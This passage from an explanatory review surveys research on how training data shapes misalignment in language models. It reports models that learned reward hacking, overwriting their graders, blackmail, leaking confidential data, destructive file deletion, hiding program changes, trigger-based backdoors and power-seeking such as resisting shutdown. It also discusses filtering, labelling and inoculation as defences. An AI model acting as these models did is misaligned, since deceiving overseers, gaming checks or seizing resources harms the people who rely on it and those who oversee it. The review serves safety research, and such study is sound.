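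Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that these models acquire a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how much each test question resembled the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to questions that resembled the data less. The average rank correlation between a question's dissimilarity to the data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Models that the researchers had simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

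Changing the format of the examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code with the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The models' internal changes also differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing the activation direction linked to its own misalignment reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Suppressing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%.

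These results are strong evidence against a single internal switch from good to evil, but weaker evidence against the idea that models adopt personas. A model that infers its character from the context should be most likely to act as a bad adviser in conversations that resemble the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which questions it will later answer badly.

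Different traits may also spread in different ways. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour spread more strongly to new subjects when fine-tuning changed only the earlier layers of a network than when it changed deeper ones. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Neither account requires the model to plan, since it may carry a character's hostility or a habit of giving bad advice into a new situation without working out how to gain anything there.

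### Documents that describe cheating

Like the model that read about Pangolin, a model might pick up reward hacking from text that only describes it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. They then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other with next-token prediction.

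The test tasks tempted models to cheat, for example by writing an exaggerated product review. The two most capable models responded as the documents would suggest:

| Model | Hacking before training | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying it never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The second set of documents is a useful control because it covers reward hacking in much the same vocabulary as the first. Exposure to the subject alone therefore cannot explain why one set raised the rate of hacking and the other lowered it. However, one mid-sized model did not hack more after training on the documents claiming that Claude hacks.

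Models rarely attempted a more serious form of cheating, which was to overwrite the code that graded them in a programming test. After minimal reward training that taught only the answer format, Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on text saying that Claude hacks, compared with 0.02% if it had been trained on neither set of texts. More realistic training then removed the increase in overwriting and almost all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to flatter users about their politics.

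The documents could also affect later training. In a further experiment, the researchers first put models through ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards the models showed very little interest in reward, and a test at that point would have shown almost no difference between them. The researchers then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. The models previously trained on documents saying that Claude hacks came to reason about reward much more often than the others.

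Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to hack rewards can also make it misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this by first training the model on documents. The model seemed to accept the documents' claims, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. The documents did influence later learning when they taught a new association instead of contradicting one the model already had.

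### Traits hidden in harmless output

A demonstrator's traits can pass to an imitator through output that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

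The cross-entropy loss partly explains this effect. The instruction slightly changes the probabilities the teacher gives to different numbers, and the student reduces its loss by matching them. If both models started with the same parameters, a small change that makes the student more like the teacher may improve its number predictions and also make it love cats. When other researchers masked the numbers on which a teacher and a student would have disagreed, the effect disappeared.

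Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the context. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student's training examples began with the standard instruction that it was Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the test included the same instruction, but in only 13% when it didn't, slightly above the original model's 9%.

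A preference for wolves is harmless and needs no planning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tried the same approach with a more dangerous habit. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

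The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action. Its first choice was destructive in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the shortness of the teacher's plans rather than its destructive habit, because a student that learned to act at once had less chance to investigate. To measure this effect, the researchers used a control teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of cases.

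The researchers also tested the models in an environment where actions took effect and each model had up to eight turns. The student of the destructive teacher permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. Each training example was a one-turn plan, so the student's habit carried over to longer tasks. But a general preference for deletion could explain this even if the student never planned across several turns.

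The filtering itself may have passed on information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the training run, but almost none of the control teacher's. The remaining tasks were therefore an unusual selection, even if each remaining plan was harmless. However, larger models picked up the habit even when the filter kept most of their data, so heavy filtering was not necessary for the habit to transfer.

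Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things mainly when given a trigger phrase, much as the Sleeper Agents model responded to the year. Its students did not acquire the conditional behavior. Such behavior may be harder to pass on this way, but the teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

### Learning from agents that take resources

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) comes closer to the case of a model imitating a power-seeking agent. Its harmful examples were whole runs by AI agents that used software tools over several steps. In one run, an agent that had to analyse students' work checked how busy the computer was, found another program using the processor, lowered that program's priority, and then finished its analysis. Other agents shut down another agent's program or used resources without permission. Taking computing power to help with a task is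 a modest form of power-seeking, and the agent had to prepare for it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the runs, and Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 of them. The examples showed only instructions, actions and results, with no reasoning. The trained model then faced simulated situations that tempted it to leak confidential information. Dixit repeated the experiment with several other sets of examples:

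| Fine-tuning data | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful runs | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps left the rate of leaking almost unchanged. The rate should have fallen if the model had learned to leak by copying the steps that took resources. Dixit concludes that the intent behind the runs had left traces throughout them. They might be in the choice of tools or the order of the actions, but the experiment does not show which. Deleting steps also leaves gaps in a run, and the experiment had no control that removed harmless steps.

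The results give little evidence that the model learned a general strategy for gaining power. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every version. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned models schemed in tests that included escaping from oversight and copying themselves elsewhere. Each main test used a single prompt, and a different wording might have changed the rates. Dixit, like Dang and colleagues, used LoRA, so neither experiment shows that hidden traits would survive training of the whole network.

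Games offer longer examples of deception. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles and must mislead the rest. The researchers consider bluffing in a game fundamentally different from real-world deception and say it should stay within games. People who play usually keep the two separate, and a model might learn to do the same. But *Story Imprinting* found that assistants can pick up habits from fictional characters, so researchers would have to test the trained model outside the game to know whether it deceives there too.

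### Crossing the demonstrator with the horizon

These experiments mostly vary the examples and keep the training method fixed. They show that training on single steps or single answers can pass on harmful behaviour, but not whether longer-horizon training on the same examples would have passed on more. A direct test would vary both the examples and the training horizon. Some models would learn from demonstrators that seek power and others from harmless ones, and each group would include some models trained with a short horizon and some with a long one. Researchers would then measure power-seeking in situations the examples did not cover.

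No published study appears to have run this test.

Part of the difficulty is that next-token prediction has no discount factor to change. The horizon would have to vary in a second stage of reward training, where a discount factor of 0 or a method such as MONA could serve as the short-horizon version. Suppose one group of demonstrators takes control in 20% of runs of the three-step example and the other in 0.1%. With the penalty β set to 1, the formula for reward training gives these rates of taking control:

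| Training | Power-seeking demonstrators | Harmless demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 0.1% |
| Imitation, then reward training with γ = 0 | 8.4% | 0.04% |
| Imitation, then reward training with γ = 0.9 | 74% | 1.1% |

In this example, the demonstrators matter more than the horizon, since the model with harmful examples and a short horizon takes control more often than the one with harmless examples and a long horizon. With β at 0.1, the order reverses. Short-horizon training would reduce the first model's rate to about 0.001%, while long-horizon training could bring the second model's rate close to 100%. A useful experiment would therefore also need to vary the amount of reward training, or its result might only reflect the amount the researchers chose.

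The test situations should distinguish copying a habit from planning. In some, gaining power should help with the task but require steps that no demonstrator took. In others, power should be easy to gain but useless because the task is about to end. A model that gains power in both kinds of situation has probably learned a habit. A model that gains power only when it will be useful is either planning ahead or copying demonstrators in a way that depends on the time remaining.

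A third set of demonstrators could test the "bad character" explanation by doing harm that gained them nothing, such as shutting down other programs when they didn't need the processor. If their imitators later sought power as often as the imitators of power-seekers, a general bad character would explain the results better than a copied plan. Dixit's results suggest that the same model should write all the examples, since two models given the same harmless tasks produced different rates of leaking. Each condition would also need many training runs. In the main experiment by Dang and colleagues, three runs that differed only in their random starting points produced destructive choices in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases.

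*SysAdmin* (2026) provides an existing way to measure power-seeking. It gives models system administration tasks and checks for signs of power-seeking, which appeared in 1.82% of tasks on average. The test readily detected power-seeking when the researchers directed models towards power-seeking goals. From a starting rate of 1.82%, an experiment would need about 1,250 independent tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

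The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, described in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), measures an agent's power in text-based games by adding up its physical energy, money, social influence and effect on other characters' well-being over a whole game. A numerical score makes small differences easier to detect, but an agent may need money or influence to win, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent seeks power for any other purpose.

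Existing work covers parts of the design. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers agents that learn a goal chosen at random from those compatible with their training. It proves that as the discount factor rises, more of those goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof concerns reward training, but imitation might favour some of the compatible goals over others.

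*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) varies the horizon in imitation. Its methods train a model to reach the same situations and take the same actions as the demonstrator, with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. In two earlier such methods, simply lowering the discount factor made the model worse at its task. The crossed test would have to allow for this, since a less capable model might seek less power only because it could no longer carry out the steps.

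## Filtering, adding and labelling training data

A faithful imitator seeks power about as often as its demonstrators do, no matter how short its training horizon is. Developers who want a safer imitator can therefore remove harmful examples from its training data, add examples of well-behaved agents, or label the harmful examples so that the model can distinguish them from the rest. They can also change the instruction that accompanies a harmful example during training.

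### How removing and adding examples change the odds

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 texts, 200 by power-seekers. A prompt matches 40 of those 200 texts and 98 of the other 9,800, so a power-seeker's text is 20 times as likely to match it as anyone else's. Power-seekers wrote 40 of the 138 matching texts, so a model that continues the prompt seeks power 29% of the time, as in the earlier example with these odds.

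Developers could remove nine in ten of the power-seeking texts, or keep them all and replace 392 unrelated harmless texts with ones in which the same kind of prompt introduces a well-behaved agent. With the replacement, the prompt would be only 4 times as likely to introduce a power-seeker as a well-behaved agent.

| Change to the data | Matching power-seeking texts | Matching harmless texts | Chance of power-seeking |
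|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| Remove 90% of power-seeking texts | 4 | 98 | 4% |
| Add well-behaved agents | 40 | 490 | 8% |
| Both | 4 | 490 | 0.8% |

Removing power-seeking texts cuts the odds of power-seeking tenfold for every prompt, provided the filter works equally well on all kinds of text. Added examples help only with prompts that resemble them, so stories about honest AI assistants would do little for a prompt about an ambitious politician. But adding examples doesn't require finding the power-seeking texts first.

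Filtering out power-seeking texts also discards harmless ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are power-seeking. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly discards 5% of the others removes 180 power-seeking texts and 490 harmless ones. A filter for power-seeking would probably make many such mistakes, because histories, court reports and crime novels all describe people who seize power.

### Adding stories of good and bad AI

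*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents to exclude most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portraits of other intelligent machines and creatures. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

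The test described 4,174 situations and offered two actions in each. The bad action would help with many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
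|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |
| Discussion of AI removed, good conduct added | 4% | 4% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, although removing text had the larger effect in the calculation above. The added documents closely matched the test, averaging about 2,800 per covered question, so they probably changed the odds by far more than a factor of five.

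The 45% in the top row is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because random guessing would produce the bad choice half the time. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, so its answers may not have reflected a consistent prediction of what an AI would do. The clearest evidence that bad examples do harm comes from a version of the experiment in which the researchers added the documents only during a short final stage of training. Documents about bad conduct then raised the rate of bad choices to 74% on the covered questions and 68% on the others, well above chance. Documents about good conduct lowered it to about 1% on both.

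The final burst used about a tenth as many artificial documents as adding them throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on a finished base model without repeating all of pretraining. The models trained on documents about good conduct showed a modest drop in ability. After further training, they averaged 45% to 47% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

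Tice and colleagues also tried adding public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These helped much less than the targeted documents. Novels devote many of their words to plot and scenery, and they rarely show an AI deciding whether to resist shutdown. A small model may also be unable to infer from the companion's behaviour in a story how it should act in its own, very different circumstances.

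These results all come from single choices between two written options. The models were too weak to carry out a plan over many steps, so the results show what the models predicted an AI would choose and are little evidence of how a capable agent would act.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system, but did not. Although the situations closely resembled the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

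The researchers then generated new responses in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%. A third dataset worked just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In it, the AI gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, but faced no temptation itself.

Imitation can explain why the reasons helped so much. Good behaviour is consistent with many motives, just as recordings of the three-step takeover are consistent with any demonstrator whose discount factor is above 0.37. An assistant that leaves a rival system alone might respect the rules, or it might not have noticed a chance to interfere. Text that explains the choice rules out some of these possibilities.

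The other approach was to train the base model on documents before teaching it to chat. Many of the documents discussed *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Others were stories that narrated how admirable AI characters made decisions and handled criticism. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

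This seems to contradict the poor results from the rewritten novels, but Anthropic's models were larger, and its stories explained the characters' reasoning and were used alongside documents that stated the principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

Training on a narrow set of good examples can mislead developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on situations built to resemble the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like situations. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence that a model won't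 seek influence in subtler ways.

### When filtering makes a model less safe

A model that has never read about harmful behaviour may be worse at recognising and refusing it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had classifiers rate web text from 0, the safest, to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had the same safety training, followed by a little training on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training. Finally, the researchers measured how often the models went along with harmful requests:

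| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewritten texts kept the facts but added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Maini and colleagues conclude that the strictly filtered model did worse because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The strict filter also gave the model a narrower range of text to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

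Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the amount of clean text constant, which avoids that problem. They trained models with about a billion parameters on filtered web text and added different amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. "Steering" in the table means shifting the model's activations away from a direction linked to toxicity, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is more toxic:

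| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model worse but the corrected model better. The researchers attribute this to concepts sharing directions, because a network has to store more concepts than it has separate directions for. A rare concept overlaps heavily with others, so it is hard to suppress without damaging them. More examples give the concept a cleaner direction. In a tiny artificial network, they confirmed that the overlap fell as a rare pattern became more common in the training data.

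When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again. The 4chan data also helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers much less than it helped steering, with the fine-tuned models' toxicity falling from 39.3 to 37.6. The same method might fail for power-seeking, because a plan to gain power over several months is harder to spot than an abusive sentence.

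Filtering has worked well at keeping dangerous scientific knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents that could teach a model about biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and cleared almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

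To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact. The result in *Alignment Pretraining* only partly fits this explanation, because filtering out discussion of AI reduced the model's bad choices, though by much less than adding good examples did.

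Power-seeking can draw on both common ideas and specific knowledge. The idea that money and allies are useful appears in almost every novel and newspaper, so no filter could remove it. A competent takeover might also need specific knowledge, such as how a company monitors its AI systems. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may want to filter detailed discussions of how to monitor a model's reasoning. However, the biology models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine could look up what the filter had removed.

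Ignorance of manipulation is also a problem when a model's job includes spotting it. A company might ask a model to check whether a supplier's emails are part of a fraud, or whether another AI agent is gathering permissions it does not need. In the 4chan experiment, the models' ability to detect toxic text improved steadily as they were trained on more of it. A model trained on no writing by con artists might likewise mistake their letters for friendly ones.

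### Labelling bad examples

Labels let a model learn from bad text without treating it as an example to follow. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score. When the trained model generated text, it started from the "good" marker. This method, called conditional training, reduced the average toxicity of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

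The loss is still the ordinary one-step loss, but each prediction now depends on the marker c as well as the earlier text:

−log p(next token | earlier text, c)

The marker is further evidence about the source. Suppose the labeller marks 95% of power-seeking texts "bad" and 95% of other texts "good", whatever the prompt. Other texts are then 19 times as likely as power-seeking ones to be marked "good". A "good" marker therefore divides the odds of power-seeking by 19, which lowers the 29% in the example to about 2%.

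The "bad" marker multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the chance to 89%. A model trained this way has learned to produce both kinds of text, so developers have to keep users from supplying the "bad" marker. The surrounding text can also outweigh the "good" marker. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely to come from a power-seeker, the model seeks power about half the time even with the "good" marker.

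Of the methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, including filtering, conditional training gave the best balance of safety and ability. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes two exceptions. Filtering led to better results on a programming test, and a method that directly penalises bad text held up better when people tried to provoke toxic answers. The paper also cites later work that got good results by labelling only a fraction of the data.

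Labels seem to work best when they appear early in training. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, labelling throughout pretraining reduced offensive text much more than adding the labels afterwards. Maini and colleagues found the same with a warning marker that they scattered through harmful passages. As the model wrote, their software dropped the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker one token later. After the training on school mathematics, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the marker had been present since pretraining, compared with about 30% when it appeared only in fine-tuning.

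### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers sometimes want to keep a bad example because it also teaches something useful. For instance, a program that cheats on its tests may still help a model learn Python. With inoculation prompting, developers put an instruction asking for the bad behaviour before each such example, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits when trained on these answers. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

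The same method limited emergent misalignment from training on insecure code and other narrow examples. The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples. When the model was later used without this sentence, it was much less likely to behave badly on unrelated subjects, but it still wrote insecure code.

This could be a serious gap for a model that imitates power-seekers. The instruction might stop the model from becoming generally malicious when it learns to copy a takeover, but the model might still carry out the takeover whenever it is in a similar situation.

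Training with an instruction that describes the narrow habit can reduce the habit itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by handling only the test case shown. When the training prompts asked for code that would fail on all other inputs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without that request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training.

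The cross-entropy loss suggests why this works. A network gives each possible answer a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of the recorded answer with a force proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave to it. If a model gives insecure code a probability of 1%, the force is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the force is only 0.1. The instruction accounts for the bad answer, so training has less reason to change the model's general character.

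Two results from Tan and colleagues support this explanation. An instruction that mentioned programming but not errors gave no protection. They also taught a model that Alice always writes in capitals and Bob always writes in Spanish, and instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that the instructions best at producing the bad behaviour before training usually protected best during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

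The method can still fail because of small details in the wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The model can also still produce the bad behaviour, as it can after conditional training. Tan and colleagues brought back the broader misalignment with several instructions, including "You write insecure code", an instruction the model had never seen in training.

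Developers do not have to know every detail of the behaviour they want to prevent. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on code that was insecure only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction describing the assistant as evil when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. The instruction did not identify the trigger, but someone still had to suspect that one existed.

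Kutasov and colleagues report that training on very well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when the responses followed an instruction to be ruthless. A bad instruction makes good conduct stronger evidence of a good character and bad conduct weaker evidence of a bad one.

### Deception that a filter cannot see

Filters and labels both depend on someone recognising the harmful text. Suppose half of the 40 matching power-seekers in the example are open about their aims and half hide them. A filter that removes 90% of the open ones and none of the others leaves 2 open and 20 hidden power-seekers. The chance of power-seeking falls only from 29% to 18%, and 10 in 11 of the remaining power-seekers are deceptive. The filtered model would seek power less often, but its power-seeking would be harder to notice.

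Labels can make this worse. If the labeller marks a skilled deceiver's text "good", the label meant to make the model imitate honest authors also makes it imitate the deceiver.

What a filter catches also depends on how much text it reads at once. A filter that judges single sentences would keep the friendly first page of a con artist's letter and remove the request for money on page five. A filter has to read the whole letter to recognise the first page as part of a fraud, and sometimes the evidence is in a different document, such as a trial report published years later. Judging all the documents in a case together would catch more plans but also discard more harmless text.

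Even a filter that finds every harmful step may not stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. When Dixit removed the harmful steps from the runs of badly behaved agents, the model trained on what remained leaked confidential information about as often as before. If developers know which agent wrote what, removing a suspicious agent's entire output is safer than editing it.

### Text written by AI systems

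Developers often do not know who wrote a web page, and AI systems write more and more of them. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitating humans does not cover AI-written pages. A developer could try to remove all of these pages, but this would discard many examples of chatbots being polite and accepting correction, and would miss any AI text that passes for human writing. Filtering by conduct seems more practical than filtering by author, although hidden motives remain a problem.

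The remedies also depend on text written by AI models. Tice and colleagues had six models write almost 15 million documents, Maini and colleagues used a Llama model to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and Anthropic had Claude write much of its own training material. If the model writing the examples of good conduct has a bad trait, the examples may pass it on, since subliminal learning can transmit traits through text that looks unrelated to them.

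That danger should be greatest when the model that writes the documents and the model trained on them started from the same parameters, as may happen when a company uses one of its models to train a closely related one. It is less likely in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the trained models were unrelated to the ones that wrote their documents. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting can limit subliminal learning. A developer could also have several unrelated models write the documents and check whether the models trained on each set behave differently. This would reveal a habit that only one of the writers had, but would miss any habit they all shared.

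Training on records of AI agents at work is risky because companies naturally keep the runs that succeeded. If agents that gathered extra permissions succeeded more often, this selection would make them a larger share of the examples, even though nobody gave any single action credit for its later effects. Suppose 2% of runs involve gathering extra permissions, and these succeed 90% of the time while the others succeed 45% of the time. Keeping only the successes raises the share to almost 4%. Because runs are selected by their overall outcome, the long-term effects of actions influence the training data before one-step training begins.

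### What later training preserves

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so the benefits of better pretraining data have to survive later training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training in following instructions and choosing better answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice in 34% of the covered questions, the filtered model in 28%, and the model trained on text about good AI conduct in 9%.

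The model trained on documents about bad conduct throughout pretraining fell from 51% to 21%, below the ordinary model. This resembles the 4chan result, in which early exposure made later correction easier. But models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining stayed at about 42%. If the pattern is real, bad examples do the least harm when they come early in training, and it is worth repeating good examples late in training. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

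*Safety Pretraining* found that the benefit of better data also persisted after further training on school mathematics. Before that, safety training had brought every model's rate of compliance with harmful requests close to zero, so tests at that point would have shown little difference between the models. After the mathematics training, the rate nearly quadrupled in the ordinary model but rose only slightly in the model trained on the full set of safety data.

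In a harder test, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward several versions of a small Claude model for harmless behaviour, and the versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their lead. But the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, and the researchers do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Tice and colleagues found that training on text about good AI conduct did not protect their models from emergent misalignment after later training on harmful examples.

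According to the formula for reward training, better data still helps in that case if the penalty strength β is high enough. In the three-step example, long-horizon training with β at 1 multiplied the odds of taking control by about 11. For the collection of 10,000 texts, the same increase in odds would raise the chance of power-seeking from 29% to 82% with the original data, and from 0.8% to about 8% with the filtered and supplemented data. With β at 0.1, the same rewards would multiply the odds by more than ten billion, and both models would seek power almost every time.
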